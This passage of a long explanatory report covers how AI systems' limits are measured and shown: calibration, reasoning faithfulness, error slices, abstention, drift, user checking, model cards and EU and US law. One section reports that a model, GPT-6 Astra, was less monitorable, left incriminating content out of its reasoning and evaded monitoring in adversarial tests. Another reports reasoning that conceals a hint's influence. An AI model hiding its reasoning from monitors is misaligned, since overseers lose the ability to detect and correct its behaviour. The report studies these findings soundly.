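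Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods pick up consistency, not correctness. Probes' performance dropped less in Tan and colleagues' tests, with scores of 75% to 86% on self-consistent errors when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of question. Adding a probe that read a second model's internal states raised the scores to 81% to 93%, because models often make different mistakes. On questions where one model kept repeating a wrong answer, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

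### Measuring calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence scores are from its actual accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
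|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points | 50% × 10 = 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 9 (45%) | 15 points | 20% × 15 = 3 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 8 percentage points. With a single bin for all 100 answers, it would be 2 points, because the chatbot's average confidence is 72% and it is right 70% of the time. In a single bin, its overconfidence in some answers offsets its underconfidence in others, so a published ECE means little without the number of bins.

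The developers could reduce the ECE to zero by displaying 80% instead of 90% and 45% instead of 30%. They would need questions with known answers to work out these corrections, which would improve calibration but not discrimination.

The better confidence signal can also depend on whether the measure is calibration or AUROC. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that training a model on human feedback can make its token probabilities less well calibrated, and that its stated confidence may then be more reliable. But Li and colleagues found that token probabilities were better than stated confidence at picking out wrong answers.

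*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards both qualities at once by using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time averages 0.1875.

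Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them almost impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, despite being one of the newer models. On the impossible questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because some wrong options were easy to rule out.

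The best models of early 2026 could give fairly useful confidence figures when prompted for them, at least on this one small test. Models are more erratic in ordinary conversation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models, and the models' confident and doubtful wording ranged from matching their accuracy perfectly to being the reverse of it. A developer who wants to display such figures would have to test them on the kind of conversation its users have.

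### Whether visible reasoning shows the limits

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader might hope it shows where the model is uncertain. To test whether this reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

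*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to check whether models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. It found acknowledgements in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually miss the influence. An earlier Anthropic study, cited in the same paper, found that reasoning was faithful only 25% of the time for some types of hint. These measurements are rather unreliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) put overall faithfulness at 69.7% when one AI judge classified the texts and at 82.6% with a different automatic method.

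The reasoning of newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports lower *monitorability* than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that someone who reads Astra's reasoning is less likely to discover what it is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it succeeded. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The tests concern misbehaviour, not honest mistakes, but anyone looking for signs that a model is unsure would have to read the same reasoning.

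Fortune (2026) reported a related worry about Astra's "looped" design, in which a model passes text through the same layers more than once and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Several outside experts were less concerned about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Probes might partly make up for this. In a different looped model, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used internal states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right. The AUROC was 76%, against 52% for surface features of the text. However, a language model trained to read the same text predicted better than those features did, so the text contained some information that they missed.

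Even faithful reasoning would not expose every seam, just as an accurate explanation of Ahmed's rejection would not show that the loan limit was out of date.

### Finding the weak groups

Each of these signals concerns a single answer, but a behaviour description needs a group of cases where the model does badly. The search for such groups is called *error slice discovery*. Developers run the model on cases with known answers, mark the errors, and look for what the errors share. According to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), these must be cases the model was not trained on, because a model often gets nearly all of its training data right, and its few mistakes there give little idea of how it will fail elsewhere.

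*HiBug2* (2025) describes two ways to conduct the search. Software can group similar failures first and have a person or another model describe each group, but this may produce a group that nobody can describe. It can also label every case with attributes first, such as "night" or "blurred" for photographs, and then compare error rates. The groups are then easy to describe, but the search can find only weaknesses that the attributes cover. At the clinic, the second method would find the flu model's trouble with children only if the records included the patients' ages.

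Both methods need cases labelled with the correct answers, which at the clinic means confirmed illnesses. Deciding which cases belong to a group takes further labelling. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce this work by selecting which cases a person should check for membership in the group, then using the answers to refine the group.

A long search will also turn up groups of cases where the model does badly only by chance. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and developers look at 100 random groups of ten cases, they should expect about one group with four or more errors. They need to check any such group on new cases before warning users about it. As a further safeguard, *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on image recognition, treats a suspected cause as systematic only if errors become steadily more common as the cause gets stronger, for example as photographs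 get more blurred.

### Letting the system abstain

If a system can detect that an answer is doubtful, it may be better for it to *abstain*, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person. The user then doesn't have to notice a cue, interpret it correctly and know what to do about it. The experiments on chatbots suggest that many users would fail at one of these steps. Abstaining also protects people who can't check an answer, like the patient who asks about a drug dose. If the system passes the question to a nurse, the nurse can look up the dose.

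The price is that the system answers less. This is what happens to the chatbot in the calibration example if it answers only above a certain level of confidence:

| Answers if confidence is at least | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| 70% | 80 | 19 | 24% | 9 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 30 |

The first step looks worthwhile because it removes 11 errors and withholds nine right answers, but the second removes only nine more errors and withholds another 21 right answers. Somebody also has to deal with the 50 questions the chatbot declines to answer. A better signal would make the error rate fall faster, so abstaining depends on the quality of the signal as much as a displayed cue does. Abstaining also applies one threshold to everybody, although a user who only wants quiz ideas could tolerate more errors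 than a patient could.

Scoring can discourage models from abstaining. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so a developer who wants to top the ranking should make it guess. Training that rewards only right answers also encourages guessing. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. A four-point penalty would raise this threshold to 80%.

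Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but better reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark in which extra training in reasoning could make models worse at abstaining.

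Models sometimes refuse for reasons other than doubt. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those were over copyright. Some models hardly ever refused and stated low confidence instead. That suits a display for users, but an automatic handover would depend on someone setting a confidence threshold.

### Rules that change after training

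Suppose a bank changes its lending rules overnight but keeps the same model, and the next morning it receives an application identical to one from the day before. Any confidence score computed from only the application and the model will be the same for both, apart from random variation, although the right decision may now be different.

Researchers who monitor deployed models use *real drift* for a change in the right answer for a given input and *virtual drift* for a change in the inputs themselves. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a general argument about detecting real drift without labels and tests it on risk decisions. When only the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed, none of its monitoring measures changed.

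Often the inputs change too, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that software can detect this mixed kind of drift. If the bank's new limit encouraged more people with four loans to apply, a monitor could detect the unusual applications, but it could not determine whether a new rule or a new advertising campaign had caused them.

Language models have difficulty detecting which of their facts are out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to name the holders of various posts, such as the coach of a football team, and tried to detect which facts had changed since training. Token probabilities, semantic entropy and probes for correctness all had an average AUROC between 49% and 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In 31% of the cases where a model wrongly named a former holder of a post,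 it was more confident than in its typical correct answer.

The researchers trained a probe specifically for this task, and it scored much higher, at 83% to 95%. It's the nearest thing to a counterexample, but they trained it using Wikidata, an outside database that recorded which posts had changed hands. Further tests suggest that the probe responds to how strongly rival answers compete inside the model. That could show that a fact is unstable, but a bank would need its own record of past rule changes to train a similar probe, and the probe still wouldn't provide the new limit. Consulting a second model would not help if its training had also ended before the change.

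The bank could instead collect new labels for a sample of cases. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes methods that use such a sample. In the earlier example of a thousand loan applications, the outdated limit affected 200, and the system was wrong on 160 of those 200. If officers checked a random 50 applications against the current rulebook, they would expect to find about eight such errors, all involving applicants with four or five loans. A sample of that size would probably miss a rule that affected one application in a thousand, and the bank would then depend on whoever changed the rule to remember that the system used it.

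## Visible limits outside the laboratory

Finding a limit is of little use unless somebody who can act on it hears about it. The bank might record a change in its lending rules but never tell Nadia, or tell her but give her no time to look at the affected applications. Experiments mostly avoid these problems because they show the information on a screen to people who are paid to look at it.

### Checking in real chatbot conversations

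Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbots when no experimenter has set them a task. They used two collections of logs, one of conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to share them. Together these gave 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message.

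A language model sorted the users' messages into three categories. *Checking* meant asking for a source, the grounds of a claim or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction. *Accepting* meant carrying on without doing either. About a quarter of the messages did not fit any category, for example because the answer had made no checkable claim. In the other 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

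That figure is approximate. One person reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but this review can't show how many checks the model missed. Some people may also have shared their conversations publicly because something in them went wrong.

The next table shows which features of an answer tended to come before a check or a challenge. Each number compares answers with the feature to answers without it. For example, 1.10 under "checking" means that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher for answers with the feature.

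| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Uncertain wording is the closest thing here to a visible limit, and it made little difference. Even the 10% may not be due to the wording. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where people would have checked the answer anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic and answer length but could not adjust for difficulty.

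The pattern was somewhat clearer when people wanted technical help. After a hedged answer, they checked slightly more (1.08) and challenged less (0.86), perhaps because a hedge gives them something to do next. For example, a programmer who reads that the fault "may be" in a settings file can ask how to check.

Overall, the features of an answer predicted what the user did next only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 55%. The AUROC for the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation was 59%. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Technical conversations were nearly three times as likely as writing conversations to fall into this group.

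Answers often gave users little they could use to check them. About 32% of answers mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that looked for such mentions was right about two-thirds of the time in a small test, so the true share of answers mentioning an authority may be nearer 21%. The logs also lost some sources. In the Perplexity records, 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no surviving link, though users may well have seen one.

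The logs don't record what users believed. Someone who opened another tab, found the answer was wrong and came back with a different question would count as accepting it, as would someone who silently disbelieved it and moved on. Someone who left without replying would not be in the data. Biswas and Lin also did not judge whether the answers were right. The 28.7% figure could be close to ideal if users questioned mainly the wrong answers, but it would represent mostly wasted effort if they questioned answers at random.

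### Failures that people notice

People can question a system only about limits they suspect. In the mid-2010s, for example, Eslami and colleagues found that 62.5% of their participants did not know an algorithm chose the posts in their Facebook news feed. These participants had assumed that friends and family were hiding posts from them (summarised in Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020, *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*).

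Eslami and colleagues built FeedVis, an interface that showed Facebook users the posts the algorithm had left out. A missing post is a hard failure to notice because nothing on the screen marks its absence. People had explained the missing posts with plausible stories about their relatives, much as Weick's account of sensemaking would predict, and FeedVis gave them the evidence to correct those stories. In a second study a year later, the same group looked at what people believed about the algorithm and how those beliefs affected their behaviour.

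Eiband and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems. They collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, written in 2018, and kept the 9,960 that gave three stars or fewer and used negative language. Software grouped these by topic, and the researchers read the most typical reviews in each group. They then described the problems in short scenarios and asked 286 people how they coped with such problems and what help they wanted.

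Eiband and colleagues used this indirect method because few people talk about "algorithms" when an app annoys them. They concluded that users need control over an app and explanations of its outputs more than explanations of its inner processes. This fits Ehsan and colleagues' view that a seam is worth showing if the user can do something about it. Eiband and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people felt that reading explanations in everyday apps wasn't worth the effort.

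Because the researchers discarded the favourable reviews, their data can't show how common the problems were. Reviews also leave out failures that users didn't recognise. For example, a woman who thought her sister was hiding posts from her would have had no reason to give Facebook a bad review.

### Designers who must satisfy a score

Chatbot users can usually ignore an answer, but employees may have to satisfy a system their employer chose. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese company that makes online advertisements. The company had been using an AI system for more than four years. The system, which the study calls AdScoreAI, predicts an advertisement's performance as a single score and gives no reasons.

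The designers' basic rule is to keep revising a new design until it scores higher than the best-performing advertisement in the current campaign. They typically submit about nine designs a day, which leaves around 50 minutes for each.

The designers knew the score could be wrong. Designers in advertising commonly track how their advertisements perform, so they get the feedback that the doctor with the flu model lacks. One had noticed that designs with winning scores did not always outperform the old advertisement. Another lost all trust in the system when a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a campaign aimed at women.

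This knowledge had only a modest effect on what they did. One designer had stopped chasing the highest possible score after seeing that high scores did not always pay off, but still made sure every design passed. Another accepted any passing score and said the real reason was lack of time. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance fits both cases, since the designers' doubts lowered their trust, but the requirement to pass and the lack of time largely determined their reliance.

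Ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent on small adjustments to get a design past the threshold. One admitted to using "non-essential strategies" when time was short. Several wanted the system to explain low scores so they would know what to change. An explanation might well save them time, but even if it showed the score was wrong, the rule would still require them to raise the score.

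Most of the researchers worked for the company that had developed AdScoreAI, and a manager chose the designers they interviewed. That could have discouraged criticism, although the designers offered plenty. More importantly, interviews can't show how often the designers were right when they disagreed with the score.

### What companies disclose

Zhou and colleagues note that popular chatbots still rely largely on generic disclaimers. Companies and independent developers put more detail in *model cards*, documents that describe a model's purpose, training, performance and limits. Many cards appear on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

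Zhou and colleagues also write that only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report the same figure in *What's documented in AI?*, which is almost certainly the source. They searched 32,111 cards for keywords that indicated a section on limitations. The cards dated from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the figure is too old to describe current practice.

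It also leaves out models with no card, which made up more than half of the 74,970 models on the site. Counting those, only about 7% of models came with a section on limitations. But people mostly download the better-documented models. Of the 100 cards for the most downloaded models, 39% had such a section.

Several newer counts exist, but they measure different things.

| Count | Date of data | What it covered | What it looked for | Share |
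|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | Any section related to risk | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | The same cards | Risk section with real content | 2% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded open models | Fields related to safety | 75% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Technical limitations | 17% |

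*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to an update. It also searched the 2022 cards and found risk-related sections in 17.3%, so the later figure of 14% probably reflects a real fall. But about 85% of the sections it found in 2024 had no substantive content. In 52,983 cards, the section still contained the template's request to fill it in. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, described actual risks, and many of those used text copied from other cards.

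The most recent figure comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. It is very close to the 17.4% from 2022, probably by coincidence. They included only models with more than 100 downloads and extracted the information with an automatic tool. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) found one in the card for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The tool therefore likely missed some limitations as well.

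Popular models have better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-related fields for three-quarters of the 500 most downloaded models that anyone can run on their own computers. *Learning From the Best* found text about intended use, limits, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

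However, Chae and colleagues report that safety sections frequently contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of observed failures or the conditions that produced them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly found, across 100 cards, that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. By this report's definitions, most of these statements are risk disclosures, and very few are behaviour descriptions.

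A model card is also written for developers, so if a company builds a health chatbot on a model from Hugging Face, the patient who uses it will probably never see the card. The company decides which of the card's warnings to pass on, and it may not know all the model's limits. Many developers train their models partly on the outputs of other models, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. A model could then inherit a weakness that its developers have no record of.

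Companies publish longer reports on the leading commercial models, often called *system cards*, that describe the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Companies can be much more candid in these reports than in the product itself. For example, OpenAI's safety overview disclosed information about monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that users could not guess from a product's warning about possible mistakes. Such details are useful to researchers and regulators, but a nurse would more likely want to know how often the model gets drug doses wrong.

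### What the law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) applies its strictest rules on showing limits to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the *provider*, usually the developer, must give the *deployer*, such as a bank or clinic, instructions for use. These must state how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how it performs for particular groups of people.

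The flu model's record with children would therefore belong in the clinic's manual. A system's manual must also describe any maintenance the system needs and how often. With that information, the bank might have remembered to check Loandao against its current rules.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The last requirement is sensible but weak, because Nadia may know that people defer to machines and still have no idea which of Loandao's outputs to doubt.

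These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. This gives developers a reason to show their system's workings, but does not oblige them to.

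A doctor could review the basis of a flu diagnosis and still not learn that the model's training data came only from adults. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the software that the 21st Century Cures Act exempts from device regulation, and recommended telling professionals which patient groups the software had not been tested on. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. The guidance is not legally binding, but the Act's conditions for exemption are.

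The rules also differ in who receives the information.

| Rule | Who receives it | In the earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, EU AI Act | The deployer | The bank or the clinic |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | The person overseeing the system | Nadia |
| Article 86, EU AI Act | A person affected by certain decisions, on request | Ahmed |
| US exemption for clinical software | A health professional | The doctor |

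Article 86 gives people like Ahmed a right to ask the deployer what part the AI system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were, but he would have to know enough to ask. None of these rules requires a warning beside each output, so a provider could describe the limit on page 40 of a manual and leave it to the bank to tell Nadia.

The EU Act and a California law also require developers of the largest AI models to disclose safety risks. Chae and colleagues point out that these duties apply mainly to models trained with computing power above very high thresholds, so they do little about smaller models.

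### What firms gain

Companies may gain little from showing their models' weaknesses. A clinic that reads figures showing the flu model performs poorly on children may buy a competitor's model that is just as bad but comes with no such figures. Practitioners who tried Seamful XAI described a similar conflict between product teams and ethics teams.

Developers do not seem to gain many more downloads by being candid about safety. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms the documentation contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used more of these terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models, so disclosure seems to depend on each company's own habits.

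Liang and colleagues selected 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed model card for each, taking about 40 minutes per card. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed. The new cards were associated with a moderate increase in downloads.

This shows that documentation need not put people off, but the model cards covered far more than limitations. Developers may have downloaded the models because the cards explained how to use them, in which case a company could get the same benefit from a card that left out every weakness. The forty minutes also covers only writing down what somebody already knows, and testing a flu model on children would take far longer.

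Buyers and regulators can change the incentive to hide a system's limits. A hospital could refuse to buy any model that came without performance figures for children. Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require similar disclosure from every provider in the EU, so candid providers should no longer be at such a disadvantage. The American exemption rewards openness, since a developer who lets doctors review the basis for a recommendation may avoid a much longer regulatory process.

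Companies' disclosures work only if somebody reads them. The template's request for information about risks was still in 52,983 cards, which can happen when nobody checks the answers. Measures of transparency can fail in the same way. Biswas and Lin warn that a score based on the number of references to experts would reward a chatbot for sounding well sourced, even if it gave users nothing to inspect.

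### Who answers for the error

Showing users a limit can also make them responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin cite, a US federal court penalised lawyers who had submitted fake court decisions generated by an AI system. The penalty seems fair, because lawyers are supposed to read the decisions they cite and can look them up.

Suppose the bank shows Nadia the card about active loans on her screen. If 200 of a thousand applications are affected and each takes 15 minutes to review, she needs 50 more hours. Without that time, she will probably accept most of the outputs as before. When Ahmed complains, the bank can reply that it had warned her, which shifts the blame to her even though the card didn't change the decision.

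The designers at the advertising company show that this worry is realistic. They knew the score could be wrong, but they could not submit a design that failed it, and they had about 50 minutes to make it pass. Telling them more about AdScoreAI's weaknesses would not have given them more power over it.

Some designers liked being able to justify a design by its score. One said that when the sales team asked why they had chosen an image, they could answer that it had won. Another felt "backed up" by the system but did not think it relieved them of all responsibility. A prominent warning about the score's errors would weaken this justification, so some users may prefer not to see one.

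Still, hiding the limit would not protect Nadia, who would have handled the rejection either way. Without the card, she would have no grounds for contesting it. The card also shows that the bank knew about the problem, which could count against the bank as easily as against her. The objection is therefore strongest against employers who disclose a limit and change nothing else.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act partly recognises this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It is not yet clear whether that support will include 50 extra hours.

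Patients who use a chatbot at home have no employer to give them the time or authority to check its answers. A warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't give a man a way to check the dose of his blood-pressure drug, and it may protect the company more than him. A pharmacist's phone number beside the answer would probably help him more than a longer warning.
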